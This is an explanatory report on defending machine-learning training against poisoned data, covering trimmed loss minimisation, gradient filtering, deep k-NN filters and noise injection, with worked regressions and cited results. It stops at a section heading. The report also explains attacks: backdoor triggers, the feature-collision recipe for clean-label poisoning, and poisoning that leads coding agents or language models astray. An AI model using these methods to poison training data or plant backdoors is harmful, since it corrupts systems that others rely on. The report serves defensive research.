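# Robust training against poisoned data: trimmed loss minimisation, deep k-NN and noise injection

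## What is poisoned training data, and what can a training algorithm do about it?

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. In supervised learning, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "frog", and training adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs agree with the labels. Poisoned data means training examples with corrupt inputs or labels, whether a careless annotator or an attacker corrupted them. Some writers use the term only for attacks. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, define it as the deliberate injection of malicious samples. This report uses the wider sense because a training algorithm receives only the examples, with no record of how an error arose. The contamination fraction, written ρ, is the share of training examples that are corrupt. For example, if 500 of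 50,000 examples are corrupt, ρ = 1%.

Developers collect much of their data from unchecked sources, and Zhao and colleagues point out that the volume makes it impractical to inspect every sample. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on a project that openly exploits this by asking website owners to feed faulty code to the crawlers that gather training data. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, described how poisoned datasets can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Anand (2026), in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, wrote that fewer than 300 files are enough to mislead a language model.

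### Ordinary training and the pull of one bad example

The numbers from 1 to 10 have a mean of 5.5. Replace the 10 with 1,000 and the mean jumps to 104.5, which is larger than nine of the ten numbers. A larger replacement can make the mean as large as you like, but the median stays at 5.5.

The mean is a very small trained model. A loss measures how badly a model with parameters θ fits one example, and ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over all examples. If the loss is the squared distance (x − θ)², that θ is the mean. The gradient of a loss is its slope, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the parameters change, and how steeply. For the squared loss the slope is 2(θ − x), so each example pulls on θ in proportion to its distance from θ. With θ at 5.5, the number 9 pulls with a strength of 7 and the number 1,000 with a strength of 1,989.

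A neural network may have millions of parameters and no formula for the best ones, so developers approach them in small steps by stochastic gradient descent. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, write the procedure as follows. Draw a random batch of N examples, compute the gradient of the loss on each, average the gradients, and move the parameters a short distance η the other way:

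θ ← θ − η · (1/N) · Σ ∇f(θ; sᵢ)

Here f(θ; sᵢ) is the loss on example sᵢ and ∇f is its gradient. One pass through the training set is an epoch. The rule treats corrupt and sound examples the same way. Still, a single wrong label among 50,000 images does far less harm than the value 1,000 did among ten numbers, and serious damage usually takes many bad examples or a few well-designed ones.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from one image collection, CIFAR-10. According to Krizhevsky, who made it with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, it holds 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all in colour and 32 by 32 pixels, divided equally among ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. It dates from 2009 and is a subset of the older Tiny Images collection with more reliable labels, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Reliable labels suit poisoning research because experimenters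 can add a known amount of corruption to data that is nearly all labelled correctly.

### The kinds of corruption

Labels can be wrong without an attacker, because annotators make mistakes and automatic labels such as clicks are only indirect evidence of the right answer. These errors can be random, scattered over all the wrong classes, or systematic, with one class repeatedly given the same wrong label, as when automobiles are labelled "airplane". Shen and Sanghavi argue that systematic errors should do more harm, since they give the network a consistent false signal. Their results for undefended training support this on one dataset only. On a small sample of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 91.2% with 30% random errors and 80.7% with 30% systematic errors. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same for the two kinds (73.6% and 73.5%), compared with 90.7% for a network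 trained on only the clean examples.

The same stated noise rate can mean different fractions of wrong labels in different papers. *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels* (Bahri, Jiang and Gupta, 2020) uses three methods to corrupt labels. "Flip" picks any other class with equal probability, which gives random errors in the sense above. "Uniform" picks any class including the right one, so with ten classes a tenth of the supposedly corrupted labels are still correct, and a stated noise rate of 50% means ρ = 45%. "Hard flip" changes a label to one fixed other class half the time, to imitate confusion between similar categories.

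An attack on overall accuracy, also known as an availability or indiscriminate attack, is meant to make the model useless for everyone. *Poison Fountain* has this aim. The attacker may alter labels, inputs or both. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the earliest known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attackers sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that the spam filter began to block real messages. Flipping labels is the simplest method, but it may require changing a large share of the data, and a developer who monitors accuracy will usually notice the result. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, left open whether such attacks can seriously damage deep networks in practice, because the known methods that keep labels intact require the attacker to alter a large part of the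 training set.

A targeted attack aims to make the model misclassify one chosen test example, such as a particular photograph of an airplane, while leaving its general performance intact. The attacker does not need to alter that photograph. According to NIST, an attacker who controls the labels can simply insert several training examples with the desired wrong label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on attackers who cannot set labels.

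A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever an input carries a trigger pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The attacker stamps the trigger on some training images, usually changes their labels to the desired class, and later stamps it on any input they want the model to misclassify. The attacker needs some control over test inputs as well as training data, but ρ can be tiny. Shen and Sanghavi placed 250 images in CIFAR-10 with a watermark as the trigger, about 0.5% of the training set. Across four trials, the undefended network classified about 90% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the attacker's answer on 96 to 98% of watermarked ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this combination to the capacity of large networks, which can memorise the poisoned samples without getting noticeably worse on the rest.

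Clean-label poisoning can serve any of these goals. The attacker may alter inputs slightly but cannot change the labels, which still look correct to a person. NIST gives malware detection as a realistic case, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus tools decide its label.

### How a correctly labelled image can do harm

Each layer of a deep network turns one list of numbers into another. The feature space is the set of vectors that a late layer computes, often the last layer before the output, and φ(x) denotes the vector for an image x. The final layer mainly draws boundaries between classes in this space, so images that lie close together there tend to get the same answer. A change in pixels too small for a person to notice can move an image a long way in feature space.

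Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe how an attacker uses this. Suppose the goal is to have a particular airplane, x_t, classified as a frog. In the attack known as feature collision, the attacker takes an ordinary picture of a frog, x_b, and searches for the image x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(x_t)‖² + ‖x − x_b‖²

The left-hand term pulls the image towards the airplane in feature space, while the right-hand term keeps its pixels close to those of the frog. An annotator will therefore correctly label it "frog". Training then shifts the decision boundary to include these poisoned images on the frog side, and the nearby airplane ends up there too.

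A defender can use the same geometry. An example's k nearest neighbours are the k training examples closest to it in straight-line distance, measured here in feature space. The altered frog's nearest neighbours are airplanes.

### Before, during and after training

A defender can clean the data beforehand, change the training itself, inspect and repair the finished model, or filter inputs once the model is in use (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*). Cleaning generally means searching for outliers. The spectral-signature method, for instance, finds a main direction of variation in feature space and discards the examples that stand out along it. Repair changes the model's parameters. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest alteration that pushes inputs into each class. An abnormally small one suggests a backdoor, which the developer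 can then remove by pruning the model or training it further.

Repair is often the only option for someone who has downloaded a finished model, but the search for the trigger can fail when the trigger is large or differs from image to image. Robust training, covered in the following sections, requires control of the training run and does not protect against an attacker who tampers with the parameters afterwards.

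*The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) lists the usual forms of robust training as changes to the loss calculation, noise added to samples, and ensembles, which spread the poison's influence across several models. Robust training overlaps with data cleaning. Abbasi and colleagues discuss both nearest-neighbour filtering and iterative trimming under cleaning, while NIST counts trimmed loss as robust training. The classification matters little, since both methods use a network's own losses or features to choose which examples to train it on.

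### Three approaches and what each takes for granted

Trimmed loss minimisation minimises the total loss over only the best-fitting αn of the n examples, whereas ordinary training uses all n. It therefore has to choose the subset and the parameters together. The defender sets the kept fraction α, and the true share of clean examples is α* = 1 − ρ. In the ten-number example, keeping nine numbers drops the 1,000 and gives an answer of 5. Shen and Sanghavi's version, iterative trimmed loss minimisation (ITLM), alternates between keeping the lowest-loss examples and retraining on them.

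Trimming assumes that poisoned examples have high loss. Shen and Sanghavi checked this by tracking accuracy on good and bad training examples separately, on CIFAR-10 with 40% random errors, 40% systematic errors or a backdoor. In all three cases, the network was more accurate on the good examples early in training. This gap may not last, because a large network can eventually fit the bad examples too. However, Abbasi and colleagues report that poisoned examples often have *low* loss early on. A defence called Anti-Backdoor Learning relies on this by treating the lowest-loss examples as suspect and making the network unlearn them. Trimming would keep those examples. Which observation holds must depend on the attack, so a defender who trims is assuming that the poison present has high loss.

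A deep k-NN filter uses labels and distances instead of loss, dropping a training example when its label disagrees with those of its k nearest neighbours in feature space. Bahri and colleagues trace the idea to a 1972 method that discarded examples inconsistent with their three nearest neighbours; measuring distance inside a trained network is newer. The filter assumes that poisoned examples sit among examples of another class. This is plausible for the altered frog and for a mislabelled automobile, which a reasonable network should still place near other automobiles. It becomes doubtful once there are enough poisoned examples to form a majority of one another's nearest neighbours, which is why Peri and colleagues advise setting k to more than twice the number of poisons.

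Noise injection keeps all the training data and adds random perturbations during training, in the hope that the poison works only if its exact values survive. *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) explains why this could work against clean-label attacks. The attacker has tuned each poisoned image to imitate a particular gradient or feature vector, so a slight further change spoils the match but does little harm to an ordinary image. This reasoning does not apply to plain wrong labels, since changing the pixels of a mislabelled automobile does not correct its label. The defender can also add noise to the labels or to the gradients. Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), for example, clips each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum. Gradient noise with clipping is based on the broader premise that no single example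 should have much influence, so it does not depend on the poison being sensitive to small changes.

### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on uncorrupted test data. Comparing it with and without a defence shows how much the defence lowers it. Clean accuracy is a poor measure of whether an attack has succeeded. A targeted attack can fully succeed by making the model misclassify one of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, which lowers clean accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

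Attack success rate is how often the attacker gets the intended wrong prediction. For a backdoor, it is the share of test inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's class. For a targeted attack, it is the share of attempts in which the model misclassifies the chosen example. Some papers call this rate poison accuracy.

Methods that drop examples are also measured by the share of poison they remove and the share of clean examples they wrongly remove. Both shares need to be read together with ρ. With 50,000 images and ρ = 1%, a filter that removes all 500 poisons and 2% of the clean images discards 990 good examples, nearly two for every poison. Peri and colleagues report both shares for 16 feature-collision attacks of 50 poisons each, all of which had succeeded against an undefended model. Their k-NN filter removed 799 of the 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images.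 A simpler filter, which discards the images furthest from the centre of their class, removed 395 poisons and 1.0% of the clean images. Clean accuracy was 74.6% with either filter, but the attack success rate was zero after the k-NN filter and 50% after the simpler one.

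## How does trimmed loss minimisation work, and when does it recover the right model?

### Least trimmed squares

Trimming dates back to Legendre, who published the method of least squares in 1805 and advised rejecting any equations whose errors "appear too large to be admissible" and solving for the unknowns with the rest, as Bhatia, Jain and Kar note in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding* (2015). The modern version is least trimmed squares, which Peter Rousseeuw introduced in *Least Median of Squares Regression* (1984). Linear regression predicts an output y from d input features x as θᵀx, the sum of the features after each is multiplied by its own parameter. The residual is y − θᵀx. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of all n squared residuals, while least trimmed squares minimises the sum of only the k smallest.

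With any loss f in place of the squared residual, and k = αn, the objective becomes

min over θ, and over subsets S of size αn, of Σ f(θ; sᵢ), summed over the examples i in S

Finding either θ or S is easy when the other is fixed. If we know θ, we can find the best S by sorting the losses and keeping the αn examples with the lowest ones. Finding θ for a given S is ordinary training.

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupt examples that can push the estimate arbitrarily far away. A single example is enough for least squares, so its breakdown point falls to 0% as the number of examples grows. *New algorithms for computing the least trimmed squares estimator* (2022) gives the same 0% for least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of absolute residuals, and 50% for least trimmed squares. Using absolute residuals limits the influence of an extreme output y, but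 not the influence of an extreme input x, which Rousseeuw calls leverage.

No method can have a breakdown point above 50% because, as Bhatia and colleagues explain, an attacker who controls half of the outputs can compute them from some other parameter vector. The data then contain two groups of equal size, each perfectly consistent with its own model, and nothing in the data shows which group is genuine. Least trimmed squares reaches 50% only when k is about half of n. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009) gives the minimum k as (n + d + 1)/2, rounded down. A defender who keeps 80% of the examples can tolerate at most 20% corruption, because beyond that some corrupt example must stay in. A smaller k makes the estimator more resistant to corruption but less precise, since it discards more good examples. A high breakdown point guarantees only that the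 estimate stays bounded, so the error can still be large.

The optimum is hard to compute. A direct search must solve one regression for every subset of size k, and with 100 examples and k = 80 there are about 5 × 10²⁰ subsets. Meng, Gómez and Mazumder (2026), in *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares*, describe the problem as NP-hard, so nobody expects an algorithm that is fast in every case. They add that popular shortcuts can end far from the optimum, and that the known statistical guarantees apply only to the optimum.

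### The alternating algorithm

ITLM, the algorithm of Shen and Sanghavi, takes such a shortcut. It alternates between the two easy halves:

1. Fit θ₀ to all n examples.
2. Compute the loss of every example under the current θₜ and keep the αn examples with the lowest losses.
3. Train on the kept examples to get θₜ₊₁.
4. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

Step 2 scores all n examples every time, so an example dropped in one round can return in the next. Step 3 can use any training method. Shen and Sanghavi take M steps of stochastic gradient descent on batches from the kept set. In linear regression, many small steps come close to the exact least-squares solution, while M = 1 takes less computation and moves θ only slightly before the algorithm selects examples again. For neural networks, they restart from random parameters in every round to make training less likely to get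 stuck.

If step 3 finds the exact best fit, the trimmed loss never rises. Choosing the examples with the lowest losses cannot increase the total for the current θ, and refitting cannot increase it for the current subset. The process therefore settles, though not necessarily at the global minimum.

### Two small regressions

Suppose the true relationship is y = 2x and the model is y = θx. The training set has five examples, with x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first four have the correct outputs 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the last has a corrupt output of 0. The defender keeps four of the five examples.

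The least-squares formula for this model is θ = Σxy / Σx², which gives 60/55 ≈ 1.09. The squared residuals are 0.8, 3.3, 7.4 and 13.2 for the clean points and 29.8 for the bad one. In one round, ITLM drops the bad point, refits on the other four and gets θ = 2 exactly.

If the bad point is moved to x = 10, still with y = 0, the first fit has slope 60/130 = 0.46. An input that large has enough leverage to pull the line most of the way down to the bad point.

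| Point | Loss at θ = 0.46 | Loss at θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| x = 2, y = 4 | 9.5 | 12.3 |
| x = 3, y = 6 | 21.3 | 27.7 |
| x = 4, y = 8 | 37.9 | 49.2 |
| x = 10, y = 0 (bad) | 21.3 | 6.0 |

The clean point at x = 4 has the largest loss, so ITLM drops it. Refitting gives θ = 28/114 ≈ 0.25. That point still has the largest loss, so the kept set and θ stop changing. The bad point now has a smaller loss than all but one of the clean points.

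The objective is still minimised at the correct value, θ = 2, where the four clean points have a total loss of zero, compared with 49 for the four points kept at θ = 0.25. An exact search over the five possible subsets of four points would find it. The iteration fails because of where it starts. From any θ above 0.57, the bad point has the largest loss, so the iteration drops it and the next fit is 2. Keeping fewer points does not always help. With the bad point at x = 11 and only three points kept, the iteration settles at 0.08.

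Least absolute deviations also recovers θ = 2 when the bad point is at x = 5. When the bad point is at x = 10, it has the same weight as the four clean points combined, so every θ from 0 to 2 fits equally well.

One remedy is to start from several random subsets and keep the result with the lowest trimmed loss. This works on five points, although only one of the five possible starting subsets of size four, the one without the bad point, leads to 2. It works less well with many features, because fitting d parameters requires at least d examples. With ρ = 10% and d = 100, the chance that 100 randomly chosen examples are all clean is about 1 in 38,000.

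### What Shen and Sanghavi proved

Shen and Sanghavi analyse a linear model in which clean outputs equal θ*ᵀx plus random noise of size σ, where θ* is the true parameter vector. The other outputs are corrupt, and the inputs are left alone. Their theorem has four conditions. The kept fraction α must be below the true clean share α*. That clean share must exceed some constant, which they do not give as a number. The sample size n must be of order d log d or more. Finally, the inputs must be "regular", which roughly means that every large subset of them determines the parameters about equally well. With high probability, each round then satisfies

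‖θₜ₊₁ − θ*‖ ≤ κₜ ‖θₜ − θ*‖ + a noise term proportional to σ

with κₜ at most 1/2, even when the corrupt outputs are arbitrary. The error at least halves in every round until it is comparable to the noise. Without noise, ten rounds reduce it by a factor of more than 1,000. If the corrupt outputs are random, κₜ itself shrinks as θ improves, and convergence is faster still.

The proof depends on a counting argument. Suppose the kept set contains b corrupt examples. Since the kept set is smaller than the clean set, at least b clean examples are outside it, and each has a loss at least as high as that of any kept corrupt example. So the residual of a kept corrupt example is never larger than that of some clean example, and the residuals of clean examples shrink as θ approaches θ*.

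The theorem also needs the regularity condition, because an example's pull on θ is proportional to its residual times its input. In the regression with the bad point at x = 10, that point had a smaller residual than the clean point ITLM dropped (4.6 against 6.2), but multiplied by 10 it was still enough to hold the line down. The theorem allows the point's corrupt output, 0 where 20 should have been, but it does not allow a single input to contribute 100 of the total 130 in Σx².

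### Why more data may not help

An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the number of examples grows. ITLM is not consistent, because the noise term in the theorem does not vanish with unlimited data. Some corrupt outputs fall by chance within the ordinary scatter around the fitted line. ITLM keeps them because their losses are low, and their share of the kept set does not fall as the number of examples grows. Their effects on the fit may not cancel out. For example, if the corrupt outputs cluster around zero, those near the line lie more often on the side towards zero and flatten the slope.

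Shen and Sanghavi saw this in simulations with 100 features. With noise of σ = 1, ITLM's error stopped falling as they added data, while the error of a regression on only the clean examples kept falling. With σ = 0.1, the difference was insignificant below about 25,000 examples, so the flaw is mostly theoretical when the noise is small.

They also proved that the exact minimiser of the trimmed loss reaches the right average loss as n grows, but the proof assumes that θ* minimises the trimmed loss over the whole population, including corrupt examples. Corrupt examples near the line can violate that assumption too, so computing the minimiser exactly would not necessarily remove the bias.

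How much of the remaining error is avoidable depends on what the attacker knows. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) studies an attacker who inspects the data before choosing which outputs to replace. Against this attacker, every method has an error of at least order σρ, however large n is. Awasthi and colleagues list weaker guarantees from earlier analyses of iterative trimming: an error of order σ, however small ρ is, from Bhatia and colleagues and from Shen and Sanghavi, and one of order σ√ρ from Pensia, Jog and Loh in *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (2020). They prove a bound of order σρ log(1/ρ) for an algorithm that first discards the most extreme outputs and then alternates much as ITLM does. At ρ = 1%, ρ log(1/ρ) is about 0.05 and √ρ is 0.1, so apart from constants the new bound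 is about half the σ√ρ bound and a twentieth of the bound of order σ. The new bound also requires more data, of order d/ρ², and inputs without heavy tails. The analysis also covers models for counts and yes-or-no outcomes.

An attacker who corrupts outputs without looking at the data is much weaker. *Adaptive Hard Thresholding for Near-optimal Consistent Robust Regression* (Suggala, Bhatia and Jain, 2019) gives a trimming method that is consistent against such an attacker even if nearly all outputs are corrupt. The method adjusts the cut-off as it runs and uses randomness to escape bad fixed points like the one at θ = 0.25 above. The 50% limit does not apply here, because building a rival model into the data requires looking at the inputs.

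### Data from several models

Corrupt outputs can also follow a rule of their own. Shen and Sanghavi treat this case as a mixture, in which each group of examples comes from a linear model with its own parameter vector. If α is below one group's share of the examples, and θ starts close enough to that group's parameters, the error relative to those parameters shrinks in each round, again down to a noise term. Each round multiplies the error by roughly θ's distance to that group's parameters divided by its distance to the nearest other group's, so the error shrinks faster as θ gets closer.

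The theorem guarantees convergence only to a model near the starting point, which may be the attacker's model. When α is small, the starting point has to be closer and the noise lower, because otherwise many examples from other groups happen to fit the current θ well enough to be kept. The theorem also assumes inputs from a standard normal distribution, so it doesn't cover attackers who deliberately choose high-leverage inputs.

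### How much corruption the proofs allow

Bhatia and colleagues had already analysed nearly the same alternation under the name TORRENT. It starts from θ = 0 with every example in the kept set, fits a regression, keeps the (1 − β)n examples with the smallest absolute residuals (a step called "hard thresholding") and repeats. A variant that needs less computation takes a single gradient step per round, and a hybrid switches from gradient steps to full fits once the kept set has stopped changing much.

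If the clean outputs contain no noise, TORRENT recovers θ* exactly, at a geometric rate, provided that β is at least ρ and

(1 + √2) · Λ / λ < 1

With a single feature, Λ is the largest sum of x² over any βn examples, and λ is the smallest sum over any (1 − β)n examples. The condition requires Λ/λ to be below 0.41, which limits how much leverage any small group of examples can have compared with the rest. In the first regression above, the ratio is 25/30 = 0.83 with the bad point at x = 5 and 100/30 = 3.3 with it at x = 10. Neither meets the condition, yet trimming worked with the bad point at x = 5, so the condition is sufficient for recovery but not necessary.

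For normally distributed inputs, Bhatia and colleagues proved recovery only for β below 1/65, about 1.5%. In their experiments, a variant of TORRENT handled 50,000 features with about 40% of the outputs corrupt, and it was more than 20 times faster than the best solver based on absolute values, with lower error. The gap between 1.5% and 40% suggests that the proven limit is loose for data of this kind, but it is not evidence that trimming would withstand 40% corruption with inputs chosen for their leverage.

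### When the attacker also chooses the inputs

*Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018) introduces TRIM, which addresses an attacker who adds examples and chooses both their inputs and outputs. TRIM applies to linear regression, with or without a penalty on large parameters, and again alternates between fitting the model and selecting examples. It first fits the model to a random subset as large as the clean data set, then repeatedly selects the same number of examples with the lowest residuals and refits until the loss stops changing. It always terminates, in practice within a few dozen rounds.

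One accuracy bound for trimmed loss minimisation needs no assumption about how the data arose. For regression without a penalty, suppose the training set has n clean examples and p poisoned ones, and let L be the average loss of a model trained on the clean data alone. The clean examples are one possible subset of size n, so the best subset has a total loss of at most nL. That subset contains at least n − p clean examples, so their average loss is at most nL/(n − p). This is 1.25L when the attacker adds one example for every five clean ones, which makes the poisoned share of the training set, ρ, 17%. As ρ approaches 50%, the bound goes to infinity.

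The bound has two weaknesses. It applies to the global minimum, whereas TRIM finds a local one. It also covers only the clean examples in the kept subset, so up to p other clean examples may fit badly, and an attacker has an incentive to cause this. Jagielski and colleagues argue that the average loss over a large clean subset should be close to the average over all clean data, but trimming selects its subset for low loss, so the two averages could differ.

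Jagielski and colleagues' experiments were more encouraging than the bound. They poisoned data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates of loans and house prices, at ρ from 4% to 20%. On house prices, the attack multiplied the squared error of ridge regression, a standard form of penalised regression, by 60. The error of Huber regression, which replaces the squared loss with a linear one for large residuals, was about three times higher still. TRIM kept the error within 1% of the unpoisoned model's on all three datasets and took an average of 0.02 seconds on two of them. Three features of the set-up favoured TRIM. The attacker optimised the poison against ordinary regression, so the attack was not adapted to TRIM. All inputs, including poisoned ones, had to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out the equivalent of moving a point from x = 5 to x = 10. The researchers also told TRIM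 how many examples were poisoned, and *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020) found that its error rises when that number is too low or too high.

### Filtering on gradients

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, showed how to make poison that trimming by loss cannot find. Their attack on ridge regression tries to make the model predict zero for everything. At θ = 0, the clean examples together pull the parameters in the direction Σyᵢxᵢ. The attacker gives every poisoned example an input along that direction and a negative output, with sizes chosen to cancel this pull, so that zero becomes the best fit. Making the inputs larger allows the attacker to keep the poisoned outputs modest, and hence their losses ordinary. A filter that removes high losses then removes mostly clean examples, which gives the remaining poison more influence.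 On these data, most of the simple filters did worse than no filter.

The SEVER defence trains a model as usual, computes the gradient of the loss on each example and subtracts the average gradient from each. It then finds the direction v along which these centred gradients vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix that has them as rows). It scores each example by the square of its centred gradient's component along v, removes the examples with the highest scores, retrains and repeats.

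This is enough in the regression with the bad point at x = 10. The slope of the loss for a single example is −2x(y − θx). At the first fit, θ = 0.46, the slopes are −3.1, −12.3, −27.7 and −49.2 for the clean points and +92.3 for the bad one. The slopes must add up to zero at a least-squares fit, and the four clean ones are all negative, so the bad point's slope has to balance their sum and is therefore the steepest. SEVER removes that point, and the next fit is θ = 2.

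When there are several poisoned examples and many features, the length of a gradient is a poor guide to whether its example is poisoned. A clean gradient in 500 dimensions can be long because small components in every dimension add up. Poisoned gradients have to point the same way to move the model, so they stand out along one direction even if none is unusually long. SEVER therefore looks for that direction first.

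The theorem for SEVER covers an attacker who replaces a share ρ of complete examples. It assumes that, at every θ, the clean gradients have a variance of at most s² in any direction and an average close to the true one. With probability at least 9/10, SEVER then returns parameters at which the slope of the true loss is at most of order s√ρ, plus the tolerance of the underlying training method. This bound does not depend on the number of features d, whereas simpler outlier removal tolerates only a share of about 1/√d. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), as in linear regression, a small slope means the loss is nearly minimal. For other models, SEVER may return a poor local solution. The theory can also require extremely large samples. The stated result for linear regression needs on the order of d⁵/ρ² examples, or about 10¹⁴ for 100 features and ρ = 1%.

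In practice, SEVER worked with much less data. On a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features and 3,084 training examples, Diakonikolas and colleagues added outliers equal to 10% of the clean data. The squared error was 1.42 with SEVER and 1.51 to 2.33 with the alternatives, compared with 1.23 on uncorrupted data. On spam classification with 1% outliers, the worst attack they found against SEVER led to an error of 7.3%. The alternatives had errors of 13.4% to 20.5%, and a model trained on clean data had 3%.

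At 3% outliers, SEVER's worst error rose to 13.5% because the model at first classified some poisoned emails correctly. Those emails had a gradient of zero, so SEVER could detect them only after it had removed other poison. With three rounds of filtering instead of two, the error on the hardest attacks fell to 7.4% or less. Any filter that relies on the current model, including ITLM, can have this problem, and repeated rounds partly solve it.

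### Filtering the inputs, or solving the problem exactly

A simpler protection against leverage is to discard unusual inputs before looking at the outputs. Pensia and colleagues proved that such a filter makes least trimmed squares, Huber regression and least absolute deviations robust to corruption in both inputs and outputs. In a simulation with 200 points, of which 10% were corrupt, filtering out 30 clearly improved least trimmed squares and Huber regression. Awasthi and colleagues extended their sharper error of order σρ log(1/ρ) to corrupt inputs by filtering first, but only when the defender knows how the clean features vary together. In the small regression, a filter that discards x = 10 would leave only clean points.

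You and Liu (2026), in *Robustness Quantification of Tail-trimming Effects for Interval CVaR Based Nonlinear Regression*, found that the filter is unnecessary if the trimmed loss is minimised exactly. They bound the error of the exact minimiser when an attacker corrupts both inputs and outputs, including for curved relationships such as polynomials and exponentials. For linear regression, their bound depends on n and ρ in the same way as the one by Pensia and colleagues. Its dependence on the number of features is worse, but a further processing step closes that gap. Filtering brought little benefit in their experiments. This fits the regression with the bad point at x = 10, where the exact minimum was right without a filter and only the iteration failed.

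You and Liu call an estimator qualitatively robust if a small enough change in the distribution of the data can cause only a small change in the estimate. They found that, for a broad class of regressions, an estimator has this property if and only if it trims the largest losses. Trimming the smallest losses as well does not affect whether it is robust in this sense.

Exact minimisation has become practical for problems with few features. Meng and colleagues solve a version in which dropping an example incurs a fixed penalty, so the penalty determines how many are dropped. An example is then an outlier whenever its residual exceeds a certain threshold. With a threshold of 1 in the regression with the bad point at x = 10, the clean point at x = 4 fits for θ between 1.75 and 2.25, and the bad point fits for θ between −0.1 and 0.1. The five points have ten limits in total, which divide the range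 of θ into 11 intervals. The set of outliers is constant within each interval, so the method needs only 11 regressions instead of a search over all 32 subsets.

With d features, the number of regions grows roughly as nᵈ. Meng and colleagues use this structure in a search that discards whole groups of regions that cannot contain the optimum, and they prove that it examines at most on the order of nᵈ⁺¹ cases. Earlier exact methods of this type could handle about 100 examples and 10 features. The new solver came within 1% of the optimum in one minute on 5,000 examples with 20 features, which no competing method did in an hour. Because d is in the exponent, the search is infeasible for a neural network with millions of parameters, so the defender has to rely on the alternating algorithm in that case.

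## Does trimming work for deep networks?

Trimming can only remove bad examples that have a higher loss than the good ones. Bad examples often do in a regression with many more points than parameters, because the model can't fit every point. A deep network can fit the bad examples too. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard networks on the result. One of them, with 1.6 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.8% on the test set, about the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95% of the random labels. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting the true ones.

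Once a deep network has memorised every label, all the losses are close to zero, so sorting by loss no longer separates poisoned examples from clean ones. Trimming therefore depends on the order in which the network learns the examples, and on measuring the losses before it has memorised them all.

### Why networks fit clean labels first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise. In another experiment, they trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random data, examples differed much less in how often the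 network got them right. Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks first learn simple patterns that many examples share. A random wrong label fits no such pattern, so the network has to learn it individually.

*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) reports that a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% random label errors predicted the true class of many mislabelled images before it memorised their wrong labels. The paper also proves that the same sequence occurs in a linear classifier if the inputs have nearly as many dimensions as there are examples.

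Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the label. Each training example pulls on the parameters with a strength proportional to 1 − p. Imagine a set of 100 images from two classes, 20 of them with the wrong label. An untrained network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so every image has a loss of 0.69 and pulls with a strength of 0.5. The clean images have a total pull of 40 and the mislabelled ones 10, so the network learns the true pattern. As it learns, the clean images pull less and the mislabelled ones pull more. The totals balance at 16 each when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8. The clean images then have a loss of 0.22 and the mislabelled ones 1.61, so trimming would separate them perfectly.

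A model that could adjust only the shared pattern would stop improving at that point, but a network with enough parameters can also fit each wrong label using details specific to that image. If it does, every loss ends up near zero and the gap in loss between correctly and wrongly labelled images disappears.

Stopping early is therefore a defence in itself. *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) proves this for networks with one hidden layer, trained on inputs that form tight clusters with one true class each. Each class has a number between −1 and 1 as its label, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart. If at most δ/8 of the labels in each cluster are wrong, then after a limited number of steps a wide enough network gives the true label for every training example, including the mislabelled ones. The errors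 may be random or systematic. With two classes labelled −1 and 1, the theorem allows 25% wrong labels, but with ten evenly spaced classes it allows only 2.8%. In practice the tolerance can be much higher. On MNIST with half the labels corrupted, a network stopped early still gave the true class for nearly all the training images.

The limit in this theorem applies to each cluster separately, and a backdoor could easily exceed it, because images that carry the same trigger may form their own cluster in which every label is wrong.

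### ITLM on mislabelled images

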